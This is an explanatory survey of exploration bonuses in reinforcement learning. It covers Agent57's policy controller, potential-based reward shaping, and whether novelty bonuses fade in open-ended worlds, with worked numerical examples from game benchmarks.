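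In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) changed both the network and the choice of policy. They used an empty room with one coin to show why the network needed to change. Picking up the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent rewarded only for the task should walk straight to the coin, but an agent with a strong novelty bonus earns more reward by avoiding it and visiting every other square. With Never Give Up's shared network, even the β = 0 policy, which ignores the bonus, struggled to collect the coin as the designers raised the maximum β. Agent57 uses one network for task value and another for bonus value, which made the β = 0 policy far more reliable. Without this separation, Agent57's average score on ten difficult games fell by more than 20%.

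Agent57 also has a controller that picks one of 32 policies at the start of each episode. It works like a gambler choosing between slot machines, where each policy is a machine and the game score for the episode is the payout. The bonus doesn't count towards the payout. Because the policies keep changing, the controller looks only at recent episodes. During training it picks at random half of the time, so that it keeps testing all of the policies.

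A similar controller chooses the policy for evaluation, and it can choose one with β above zero. In some games, including Gravitar and Beam Rider, it started with exploratory policies and moved to more task-focused ones as training went on, as a skeptic would expect. In Hero, it generally chose a high β throughout. Agent57 was the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, and it did so without requiring the final agent to stop seeking novelty. The controller keeps choosing novelty-seeking policies where they raise the score. A designer who wanted an agent that doesn't seek novelty could restrict the choice to β = 0, though this might lower the score. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) kept both the family of policies and the controller.

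The agent in *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) switches within an episode between a mode that pursues only the RND bonus and one that pursues only the task, and a separate process measures how well the task mode performs. Across seven Atari games, high scores commonly required the agent to explore for far less than half of its steps.

### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

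A different approach leaves the bonus on permanently but makes its total the same for every policy. This is potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward at each step is γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is the potential that the designer assigns to each state. Over the first three steps, with the usual discounting, the extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

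The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything cancels except the two ends. After T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, because γ is below one. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

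For example, suppose a hall has potential 0 and a doorway has potential 10, with γ = 0.99. Stepping into the doorway gives a reward of 9.9, and stepping back gives −10. Discounted by one step, the second reward is −9.9, so the round trip adds up to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that single steps in a loop can still carry a positive reward, because only the discounted total is fixed. It also restates the converse, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Among extra rewards that depend only on single moves, no other form is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the task reward.

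The argument needs a correction when episodes end, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where and when the agent finishes and could favour one ending over another. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the standard remedy of setting the potential of every final state to zero. The potential can change during training without breaking the guarantee.

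Ordinary exploration bonuses lack this form because the reward is never subtracted later. An agent that visits ten new states collects ten bonuses and keeps them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses paid at every step can favour longer episodes or lead the agent to delay finishing, as with the coin in the empty room. A bonus paid only once can't build up like this, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

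Forbes and colleagues tested several ways of converting an ordinary bonus into a harmless one, using RND in Montezuma's Revenge. In one method, PBIM, the agent keeps its bonuses until the last step of the episode, when they are all subtracted. Since later rewards count for less, the subtraction has to grow by a factor of 1/γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus from 100 steps earlier takes a penalty 2.7 times its original value. Episodes in this game can last 4,500 steps, and over that delay the factor exceeds 10¹⁹. The enormous penalties ruined the learning, and the agent stood still and never scored.

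A more general method, GRM, lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward. Short delays worked best, and Forbes and colleagues chose a delay of one step. With that delay, the agents learned something but scored significantly worse than agents with the unconverted bonus. Subtracting the bonus almost at once also removes most of the encouragement to explore.

ADOPS, their own method, doesn't require every policy to collect the same total. It interferes only where the bonus would reverse a preference:

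1. The agent learns separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus.
2. For each action it takes, it checks whether the action is worse for the task than its current policy is on average.
3. If the action is worse but the bonus would make it look at least as good overall, ADOPS cuts the bonus until the action looks slightly worse again.
4. If the action is at least as good for the task but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus until the two are level.
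5. In all other cases the bonus stays as it is.

Suppose the current policy is worth 10 in task reward and 3 in bonus, for a total of 13. An action worth 9 in task reward and 5 in bonus would total 14 and be preferred. ADOPS lowers that action's bonus by just over 1, which brings its total below 13, so the current policy still ranks higher. An agent can therefore keep receiving a bonus for as long as it trains.

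Forbes and colleagues proved that ADOPS preserves the best policies, assuming the learning algorithm doesn't settle on a policy when a slightly different one is clearly preferable. The proof also relies on estimates of future reward, which are poor early in training, so they tried a version that phases in the corrections gradually. It scored significantly higher than the plain RND bonus, and all versions of ADOPS beat the annealed bonus and both repayment methods. They contrast ADOPS with EIPO, which adjusts the bonus's weight automatically but has no guarantee about the best policy.

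This is good evidence that a bonus can last without changing the best policy, but it comes from one game. The plain bonus also had a coefficient of 1, which Forbes and colleagues suspect is too high, so better tuning might close some of the gap.

### Shaping over what the agent knows

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give a more general account of when a bonus is safe. An agent in training doesn't know which environment it is in, so they define the agent's situation as its physical state plus everything it has observed so far. Learning something then counts as moving to a new situation. This model is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), and in it any exploration bonus is a reward for moving to a different state of knowledge.

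The value of a situation has two parts. The value of information is how much more reward the agent can expect because of what it has learned. The value of opportunity is what its physical position would be worth if it had learned nothing. Exploring a new part of a maze has value as information even if the area is empty, because the agent has less left to search. Watching random images on a television has no value as information, though a prediction-error bonus rewards it. Lidayan and colleagues explain harmful bonuses as signals that match neither kind of value well.

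The cancelling argument also holds if the potential Φ depends on the agent's whole history. When γ = 1, for example, information gain is exactly the rise in a potential that measures how certain the agent is. Lidayan and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form, and only this form, always preserve the learning strategy that collects the most reward on average while the agent is still finding out which environment it is in. The result applies most directly to systems that train other learning systems.

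For ordinary training they also require that the potential has an upper limit and never decreases. Under these conditions it must eventually almost stop rising. Within an episode the terms cancel as before, and only the final potential depends on the policy. Once the potential has nearly stopped rising, no policy can gain more than a tiny amount ε from the bonus, so a policy that is best for the combined reward is within ε of the best for the task. The proof assumes episodes of equal length. If one ends early, the agent must receive the remaining shaping rewards at its last step. Like Strehl and Littman's result, the theorem gives no estimate of when the potential levels off.

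Their simplest test has 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9 and n levers tried, a new lever brings an extra reward of 0.9 − 0.1n and an old one −0.1n, so a new lever always earns 0.9 more. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull brings the same extra reward of −10, and the bonus no longer favours any lever. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without one, and they still learned to pull the rewarded lever every time. With a bonus for varied choices, which lacked the required form, agents kept switching between the rewarded lever and the others indefinitely.

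In Mountain Car, Lidayan and colleagues compared three uses of the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

- As a plain bonus, it taught agents to avoid the goal so that they could go on collecting it.
- As an ordinary potential, it did no harm but also didn't help, perhaps because the car lost reward each time it rolled back.
- As a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, it helped agents explore further and reach the goal sooner, without the harmful behaviour.

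Prediction error doesn't fit the theorem directly, since it can go up as well as down. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing it with the best accuracy the agent's model has so far achieved on a fixed set of examples, plus an ordinary potential for states that are hard for a fixed model to predict. An agent can't keep improving that accuracy forever by watching random television.

### Guarantees and real training

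Most of these guarantees concern policies that are the best possible for the reward the agent receives, and real training usually stops short of that. Lidayan and colleagues answer part of the objection. Potential-based shaping changes the value of every way of learning by the same constant, so one that is within 5 of the best with the bonus is also within 5 of the best without it. They also cover an agent that looks only k steps ahead. Its loss, compared with the best way of learning, is at most

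2γᵏ(Φmax + Rmax × γ/(1 − γ))

where Φmax and Rmax are the largest sizes of the potential and the task reward. With γ = 0.99, Φmax = 10 and Rmax = 1, an agent that looks 500 steps ahead loses at most 1.4 out of a possible 100, and only 0.13 of that limit comes from the bonus. For an agent that looks 100 steps ahead the limit is 80, which guarantees very little.

The harder part of the objection is that a bonus affects the course of training, and so which imperfect policy the agent has when training stops. PBIM left the best policy in Montezuma's Revenge unchanged, but the agent it trained didn't move. *PhysEDA* (2026), a framework for automated electronic design, uses a potential-based reward and still anneals its weight from 1 to 0 over 200 rounds of training. Its reason is that a strong shaping reward can dominate early on and steer the agent towards designs that the potential favours but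 the task reward does not.

Designers also have to choose these protections. Andres and colleagues listed nine exploration methods and found that seven kept β constant. Pîslar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most methods of this kind use the bonus throughout training. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that designers must convert a bonus into a safe form by hand. Designers may also have a reason to keep the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, annealing the plain bonus to zero made the agent worse at the game, so a designer who went by the score alone would have left it on.

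## The case that novelty does not run out in an open world

A designer who leaves a plain bonus switched on is relying on it to fade by itself. The proofs that it will fade assume that the agent eventually runs out of unfamiliar states. That may never happen in an open world, where new situations keep appearing however long the agent acts. The bonus for any one state still shrinks with each visit, but the agent can keep collecting bonuses from new states.

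### Counting states in a growing world

The 1/√n bonus totals about 2√(ST) for S states visited equally often over T steps, or 2√(S/T) per step. That average falls to zero if S grows more slowly than T, but settles at a positive constant if S grows in proportion to T.

Suppose an agent finds one new state for every ten steps, spends ten steps there and moves on. Each state earns it

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√10 ≈ 5.02

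so the average is about 0.5 per step, and it is still 0.5 after a billion steps. (The formula 2√(S/T) gives 0.63, because it overestimates the sum when each state gets only a few visits.)

The table compares three worlds that all have 1,000 states after ten thousand steps. It gives the average bonus per step so far, assuming every state has been visited equally often.

| Number of states | 10 thousand steps | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
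|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Grows as 10√T | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Grows as T/10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A faster-fading bonus lowers the constant average bonus per step but doesn't reduce it to zero. With a 1/n bonus, the agent that moves to a new state every ten steps averages 0.29 per step. Even with a 1/n² bonus, whose total for any one state is finite, it averages 0.15. If growth slows to one new state per thousand steps, the 1/√n bonus still averages 0.06 per step indefinitely.

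Strehl and Littman's guarantee fails for the same reason. Their limit on the number of poor steps grows with the number of states, so it becomes infinite in a world with infinitely many states.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) give the example of a chatbot in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. As a conversation progresses, the person never returns to the same state, so methods that rely on revisiting states can't help. They expect the same difficulty for an agent that proves mathematical theorems. If a designer counted whole conversations as states, nearly every message would earn the full first-visit bonus, even a complaint about a late parcel when the chatbot had already handled a thousand like it.

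### Novelty depends on the features

The parcel example also suggests the skeptic's best reply, which is that whether the thousandth complaint is new depends on how the agent represents it. If the agent describes every experience with the same limited set of features, it can run out of novelty even in an infinite world.

The elliptical bonus makes this reply precise. The algorithm describes each experience by a feature vector x, a list of d numbers, and keeps a matrix

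V = I + the sum of xxᵀ over all experience so far

where I is the identity matrix, which sets the amount of regularisation to one and lets the algorithm compute a bonus before it has any data. The squared bonus for a new experience is xᵀV⁻¹x. It is large when x points in a direction that earlier experience hardly covered.

Counting is a special case of the elliptical bonus. If every state has its own feature, which equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the squared bonus after n visits is 1/(1 + n), so the bonus is roughly 1/√n. *RLeXplore* (2024) classes E3B, a method built on the elliptical bonus, as a generalisation of counts to high-dimensional spaces. Unlike a count-based bonus, the elliptical bonus for a state also falls when the agent visits other states with similar features.

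A result called the elliptical potential lemma limits how much of this bonus an agent can ever collect. If no feature vector is longer than one, then

total squared bonus ≤ 2d ln(1 + T/d)

*Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) states the lemma in a more general form and credits it to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. The argument takes four steps:

1. The determinant of V, a single number, measures how much of the feature space the agent's experience has covered. It starts at 1.
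2. Each new experience multiplies the determinant by 1 plus the squared bonus.
3. Because the vectors have limited length, T experiences can raise the determinant to at most (1 + T/d)ᵈ. They reach that value by spreading evenly over all d directions.
4. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum. A squared bonus b² between 0 and 1 is never more than 2 ln(1 + b²), which gives the limit.

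With 100 features and a million steps, the total squared bonus is at most about 1,840, or an average of 0.0018 per step. After a hundred million steps, the limit rises to only about 2,760.

The unsquared bonus adds up to more than the squared one. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) gives a limit of √(Td ln(1 + T/d)) on the total when the algorithm adds each experience to the matrix before computing its bonus. In the same example, that is about 30,000 over a million steps, or 0.03 per step, and this average also goes to zero as T grows. The paper cites a proof by Li and colleagues that the total can grow this fast with a single feature, so the limit can't be lowered much in that case.

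The lemma holds for any sequence of feature vectors, whatever world produced them. It doesn't require any state to repeat, and it applies even to an agent that only seeks the bonus. This makes it a much stronger argument for the skeptic than the limit for a fixed number of states. But the agent receives no bonus for anything its features leave out. If they record positions but not colours, a red door and a blue one in the same place count as the same experience.

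The lifetime limit also requires the algorithm to keep the same matrix throughout training, but E3B resets its matrix every episode. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) explains that E3B rewards the agent for moving away from what it has encountered in the current episode. With 100 features and episodes of 1,000 steps, the total bonus is limited to about 480 per episode. Over a million steps that allows 480,000, compared with 1,840 for a matrix that never resets. In language-model training, *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) computes an elliptical bonus from 512 numbers that summarise a model's internal state. It builds a new matrix for each group of answers, so the lifetime limit doesn't apply there either.

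### Agents that add features

The skeptic's reply also assumes that d stays fixed. If an agent adds one feature for every ten steps, d is T/10 and the limit becomes

2 × (T/10) × ln 11 ≈ 0.48T

which allows a squared bonus of 0.48 per step for ever. An agent can collect a good part of that. If each new feature describes ten successive experiences and then never appears again, those experiences earn squared bonuses of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, an average of 0.29 per step. Adding features has the same effect as adding states.

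Slower growth does not stop the bonus from fading. If the number of features grows as √T, the limit on the bonus is 0.014 per step after a million steps, and it keeps falling. The skeptic's argument therefore still holds if the agent keeps adding features, as long as their number grows more slowly than the number of steps.

One argument is that a curious agent would try to expand what it can learn. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) treats curiosity as a drive towards patterns that the agent can currently learn to predict or compress better. An agent can be curious only about what it can sense, model or act on. If its sensors, memory or computing power limit its learning, it should prefer actions that relax the most important limit, after accounting for the resources they use. A robot that had learned all it could from its camera would then have a reason to get a better one. This is a proposal,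 and it requires an agent that can upgrade itself. In a typical game experiment, the designer fixes the size of the network. Even then, training can change what the features measure, and if the algorithm rebuilds its matrix to match, old experiences can become novel again.

Whether the extra features are worth having is a separate question. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) measure how much an agent must know to earn a given reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep gaining useful information at a constant rate. Their theory covers bandits, which are problems like choosing among a row of slot machines, where an action affects the immediate reward but not what happens next.

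Most familiar bandits fail this test. If d unknown numbers determine the average payouts and the noise follows a bell curve, the information an agent can gain in T plays grows only like d log T. Even an infinite row of slot machines fails if the machines' payouts are independent and similar in advance. There is always an untried machine, but after T plays the agent has tried at most T of them, and it takes only log T of information to pick out the best. Novelty never runs out there, but it becomes less useful, while a count-based bonus would still reward every new machine in full.

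Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example, the "insatiable linear bandit", is like an endless wall of switches. In each round the agent turns on any finite set of them and observes one noisy total. Each switch adds a fixed, unknown amount to the total. These amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about one switch in six adds a positive amount. An agent that knew the exact amounts for the first m switches could earn about 0.083m per round by turning on only the ones with positive amounts.

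They compare three kinds of agent:

- An agent that considers only the first M switches can never make use of more than M bits of information, whatever learning algorithm it runs.
- An agent that considers every switch at once and uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing a guess at random from its current beliefs and acting as if the guess were true, turns on far too many bad ones. As the number of switches it considers grows, its expected reward falls without limit.
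- An agent that applies Thompson sampling to a growing number of switches, on a suitable schedule, keeps gaining useful information at a constant rate.

The successful agent has no exploration bonus. It keeps exploring because new switches raise its task reward. This is instrumental exploration, in which an agent seeks information only because it helps with another goal. So endless exploration isn't necessarily a sign that a bonus has distorted the agent. The example also shows that an agent has to widen its view to do well in some worlds, which weakens the skeptic's hope of a fixed d. But Zhu and Van Roy had to supply the schedule themselves, and they have not extended the definition beyond bandits.

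### Worlds bigger than the agent

In 2024, Javed and Sutton gave a more general reason to expect endless learning, the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world always exceeds the agent's capacity. The agent can't learn one final solution and stop, so it does better by continually adjusting an approximate solution to whatever part of the world it is in.

The underlying idea appears earlier, in *Embedded World-Models* (2018) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. An agent is part of its own environment, so to model that environment in every detail, it would also have to model itself in every detail. That self-model would need to be as big as the agent.

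Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They model the world as an unlimited computer that follows the same simple rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid whose cells turn black or white depending on their eight neighbours. An agent is a program running in a finite part of the grid. The world is always larger than the agent, and there are always patterns of behaviour that the agent can't produce.

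They then propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = complexity of future behaviour − complexity of future behaviour given the past

Complexity here is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Interactivity is high when the agent's behaviour is complicated but predictable from its experience. Nobody can compute this exactly, so Lewandowski and colleagues instead take the prediction error of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor and subtract the error of the predictor that keeps learning. They prove that an agent maximising this quantity does worse if it stops learning, and that its capacity limits how much it can achieve.

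Part of this result follows almost directly from the definition, because the two errors are equal and the score is zero if the predictor stops learning. The theorem shows that a designer can define a curiosity reward that an agent can't satisfy permanently, and Lewandowski and colleagues suggest using interactivity as an intrinsic reward. Because it relies on this definition, the theorem doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary task must keep learning.

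The agent in their experiment had no outside world to explore. It observed only its own actions and had to keep producing patterns that it could learn but had not yet learned. A deep linear network, whose layers only add and scale their inputs, kept doing this by producing slowly changing waves, and larger networks sustained higher scores. A standard nonlinear network collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. So an agent can create its own novelty without an outside world, but its curiosity signal can also fade while there is still plenty to discover, because its network can no longer learn.

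Under the big world hypothesis, a prediction-error bonus can persist where a lifelong elliptical bonus fades. An agent with fixed features gradually uses up the elliptical bonus, even in an infinite world. But the same agent lacks the capacity to predict everything it meets, so it can't reduce its prediction error to zero.

### Exploring rarely, for ever

Other theoretical work studies ideal agents with no limit on capacity. Cohen and colleagues (2019) describe an agent called Inq, for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which starts by treating every computable environment as possible, including worlds that keep producing new states, and considers simpler environments more likely. Inq plans "expeditions" of different lengths and is more likely to take exploratory steps when it expects to learn more from them. They proved that its performance approaches the best possible from its current position,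 a property called strong asymptotic optimality.

They also proved that Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero. Its initial beliefs have finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information about which environment it is in. A world can keep producing new states while following rules that the agent gradually learns, much as a short program can print digits forever. This supports the skeptic even in an open world, but the proof requires Inq to include the true environment among its possibilities and reason about all of them, which no agent inside a bigger world could do.

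An agent can keep exploring forever even if its probability of exploring goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. It explores about 14 times in the first million steps and 21 times in the first billion, and it never stops for good. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the expected number of explorations over all time is only 1.6.

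Even rare exploration can be fatal if it goes on for ever. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved this for any agent with a guarantee like Inq's. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action a few times and never will again, though it keeps getting the chance.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but would give it the maximum reward for ever after one more try.
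3. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, so it must try again.
4. The agent therefore tries everything it keeps having the chance to do, over and over, including things that might destroy it.
5. If each dangerous attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero.

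If ε is one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is below 0.005%. The agent can avoid destruction only if it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world can normally harm itself. They assume that no part of the true environment gives nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found such a place could safely stop exploring.

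The guarantee does not protect the agent from traps, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing could get it out. Much of reinforcement-learning theory avoids the problem by assuming the agent can reach any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent.

The theorem is about the infinite future and gives no timescale. An agent that made one of these dangerous attempts with probability 1/t at each step would make about 14 in its first million steps. At ε = 0.001, it would have a 98.6% chance of surviving them. The theorem also applies to every exploration method that has the guarantee, whether or not it uses a bonus. The skeptic can conclude from it that an average that goes to zero is not enough to make exploration safe.

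One option is to give up the guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have it and may stop exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two buttons. Button 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Button 1 gives 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% chance to button 1 never giving a reward and a 25% chance to it giving 1 from the start. With γ = 0.9 and values scaled so that the maximum is 1, trying button 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

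Suppose the agent tries button 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that button 1 will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103. Another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent presses button 0 from then on. If button 1 starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent never finds out.

This doesn't settle how much a Bayes-optimal agent will explore. In a discussion of his post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen points out that it depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and that almost any behaviour is optimal for some set of them. One commenter objected that real agents needn't test every possibility, because they know a great deal in advance and can be confident, for example, that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.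 He advises against exploration because it "isn't safe".

Cohen and colleagues instead propose handing exploration to a mentor, such as a trained pilot if the task is flying. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. The safety of this arrangement depends entirely on the mentor.

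### Places the agent has never seen

An endless supply of new states keeps a bonus from fading only if the agent reaches them. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward bonus raises the agent's value estimates for the actions leading to a state only after the agent has visited that state and received the bonus. The bonus encourages the agent to return, but it doesn't by itself attract the agent to states it has never visited.

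Strehl and Littman's algorithm avoids this because it adds a bonus to every action in its plans, whether or not the agent has tried it. In a method such as RND, a network has to learn from the bonuses the agent has already received, and Wahab and colleagues argue that its estimates are unlikely to be high for untried actions. Random moves or similarities between states may still take the agent somewhere new. An agent might also learn that walking away from familiar ground usually brings a bonus. None of this is guaranteed, so an agent in an infinite world may settle in one area and collect smaller and smaller bonuses.

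Wahab and colleagues' remedy adds the bonus to the value of an action instead of to the reward:

1. Create several random networks that assign a value to every action in every state, and freeze them as targets.
2. Work out the rewards for which each target would be the correct value function.
3. Train a second set of networks to predict the targets' values from those rewards.
4. Use the largest error among them as the bonus for an action, and choose the action with the highest estimated task value plus bonus.

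In Wahab and colleagues' method, an untried action is likely to have a large prediction error, so it looks attractive before the first visit. The method did better than RND in tests on several standard exploration problems. It makes the agent less likely to miss novelty, which strengthens the case for endless exploration in an open world. But they also designed the bonus to fade so that the agent eventually stops exploring. Each predictor has the same form as its target, so its error can go to zero.

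### Long runs in game worlds

Games can be used to test whether bonuses last. Matthews and colleagues describe Minecraft's worlds as effectively infinite, while NetHack, a game of about fifty dungeon floors, generates a finite world for each episode. Their game, Craftax, combines ideas from both. It has 19 kinds of creature, and its nine floors and the effects of its potions change every episode. The agent earns task rewards for 65 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or defeating a zombie.

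Matthews and colleagues trained agents on Craftax for a billion steps, which they equate to more than six years of continuous human play. They compared a standard learning algorithm with versions that added RND, ICM or E3B, and ran each ten times. None of the three bonuses improved the task reward, and E3B lowered it significantly. Matthews and colleagues suspect that the task rewards were frequent enough to learn from and that the bonus distracted the agents. E3B's agents did explore differently, and they were the best at eating a plant. This was perhaps the hardest achievement in an earlier version of the game, and the highest-scoring agents ignored it.

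This fits the view that an episodic bonus keeps its influence through a very long run, but doesn't establish it. The comparison covers task rewards and achievements, which a bonus can lower either by misdirecting the agent early in training or by distracting it until the end. The agents also made no appreciable progress on the second underground floor, so after a billion steps they had not yet encountered most of the game's novelty.

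Craftax is also less open than the skeptic's argument suggests. The version in these experiments describes each moment with 8,268 numbers. Suppose a designer scaled these numbers to meet the elliptical lemma's conditions and kept one matrix throughout. The total squared bonus over a billion steps would then be at most about 194,000, or 0.0002 per step on average, so the bonus would almost disappear even as the worlds kept changing.

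More recent Craftax results suggest that agents may not need the bonus. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026), agents were trained for a billion steps with a method called RePPO, without an exploration bonus or extra reward for varied actions. They were competitive with agents that had such rewards, including RND agents. That comparison is also based on task reward, so neither set of Craftax results shows whether the bonus levelled off or kept falling.

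Direct measurements of decay come from smaller worlds. Andres and colleagues found that intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid kept decreasing as they lengthened training for harder tasks, which left the agents less inclined to explore. Raileanu and Rocktäschel measured the early decline in MiniGrid too. Its mazes rearrange the same few parts, mostly walls and doors, so the number of features an agent needs hardly grows. Both studies confirm the skeptic's claim for worlds of that kind, but neither tests it in a world that keeps adding new kinds of things. A direct test would record the bonus over billions of steps in a game like Minecraft, along with how much of the world the agent had reached.

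## Whether the bonuses used in practice really decay

A bonus can also persist in a small, closed world where nothing new is left to find. Most current bonuses come from neural networks, and designers usually rescale them before the agent receives them. Either the network or the rescaling can keep the bonus high.

### Four sources of prediction error

Burda and colleagues give four reasons why a model's predictions may be wrong:

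1. The model has had too little data of the kind it now faces.
2. The outcome is random.
3. The model is too weak for the task or lacks information that it needs.
4. Training has failed to find the best version of the model.

Only the first has to shrink as the agent gains experience. Suppose a model predicts the next toss of a fair coin, with tails as 0 and heads as 1, by averaging the tosses so far. After n tosses its expected squared error is

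0.25 × (1 + 1/n)

The 1/n part comes from a lack of data. The error falls from 0.275 after ten tosses to 0.2525 after a hundred, when this part has almost disappeared. The 0.25 comes from the coin's randomness and never changes. A weak model also causes error that more data won't remove. If an agent can't see whether a door is locked, it will keep mispredicting what happens when it pushes the door. The fourth source of error may or may not shrink, depending on the training algorithm.

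Burda and colleagues note that real prediction errors mix all four. A bonus based on them can therefore fall at first and then level off well above zero, at a value unrelated to novelty.

### The noisy-TV problem

Randomness does the most harm when only part of the world is random. The bonus falls everywhere else, so the random part becomes relatively more attractive the longer the agent trains. The noisy-TV problem is named after the standard thought experiment, a television showing static. OpenAI built a version of this in a simulated maze, with a television that played random channels.

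Less obvious sources of randomness have the same effect. Researchers often make Atari games slightly unpredictable with "sticky actions", where the controller sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the current one. OpenAI points out that this makes the move from one room to the next unpredictable, so an agent could keep earning a bonus at a doorway however well it knew both rooms. In Bowling, an agent trained only on prediction error played better than agents trained on the score. OpenAI's explanation is that the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike, so the agent earned a bonus for bowling strikes.

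RND removes the second and third sources of error because its target is fixed and the predictor can copy it. OpenAI calls the method immune to the noisy-TV problem for this reason. But the immunity covers only the prediction task, and each frame of fresh static is still an image the predictor has never trained on. Its error falls if it generalises well from old static to new, but otherwise the first source of error never goes away.

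Hou, An and Du tested this in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* with a version of Mountain Car. They added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. RND agents visited 45.5% of the possible combinations of position and speed without the noise and 28.0% with it. Part of that loss may come from time spent frozen, which would slow down any agent that sometimes took the action by accident. Still, the best method in the test lost only 12% of its coverage, compared with 38% for RND.

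In *DEIR*, Wan, Tang and colleagues (2023) added a little noise to every number in every observation in MiniGrid. The existing methods, including RND, lost nearly all of their task reward in three-quarters of the noisy tasks. The agent can't approach or avoid this kind of noise, because it is in every observation. Every observation therefore looks new, and the bonus stays high but no longer guides the agent. DEIR's own bonus, which gives more weight to novelty that depends on the agent's actions, lost at most a quarter of its task reward.

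ICM's focus on what the agent controls can fail when the agent also controls the noise. In the Mountain Car test, an ICM-style agent covered 90.9% of the space without noise and 12.8% with it, the worst result of the seven methods. The agent could switch the noise on and off, so the method probably treated it as relevant.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

Another remedy is to reward the agent for how much its model improves. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces both ideas to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 first proposed a reward for prediction error and then one for the reduction in error. The coin soon yields no reward under the second rule, because the model's error on it is about 0.25 both before and after each update. Burda and colleagues knew of such methods but thought they needed too much computation to use at scale.

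Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, lowers the cost with a second network. This network learns to predict how large the main model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

predicted log error before the update − actual log error now

When the error on a transition falls from 0.08 to 0.04, the bonus is ln 2, or about 0.69. A fall from 0.0008 to 0.0004 gives the same bonus, because the logarithm depends only on the ratio of the two errors. The bonus therefore fades only when each update removes a smaller fraction of the remaining error. For example, if the error falls as 1/n over n updates, the bonus also falls roughly as 1/n. Hou, An and Du proved that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing new.

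One test measured the bonuses directly. A handwritten 0 was always followed by the same image, while a handwritten 1 was followed by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus reached zero for both kinds of transition after about 150 steps. AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and gave the two kinds of transition different bonuses along the way. EDT, an episodic bonus based on how far apart two observations are in time, was higher for the random transition throughout.

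Hou, An and Du also found that rewarding learning progress does not always produce the most exploration. In Mountain Car without noise, LPM covered 76.5% of the space, while four other methods covered between 82% and 91%. LPM ranked first only when noise was added, covering 67.0%.

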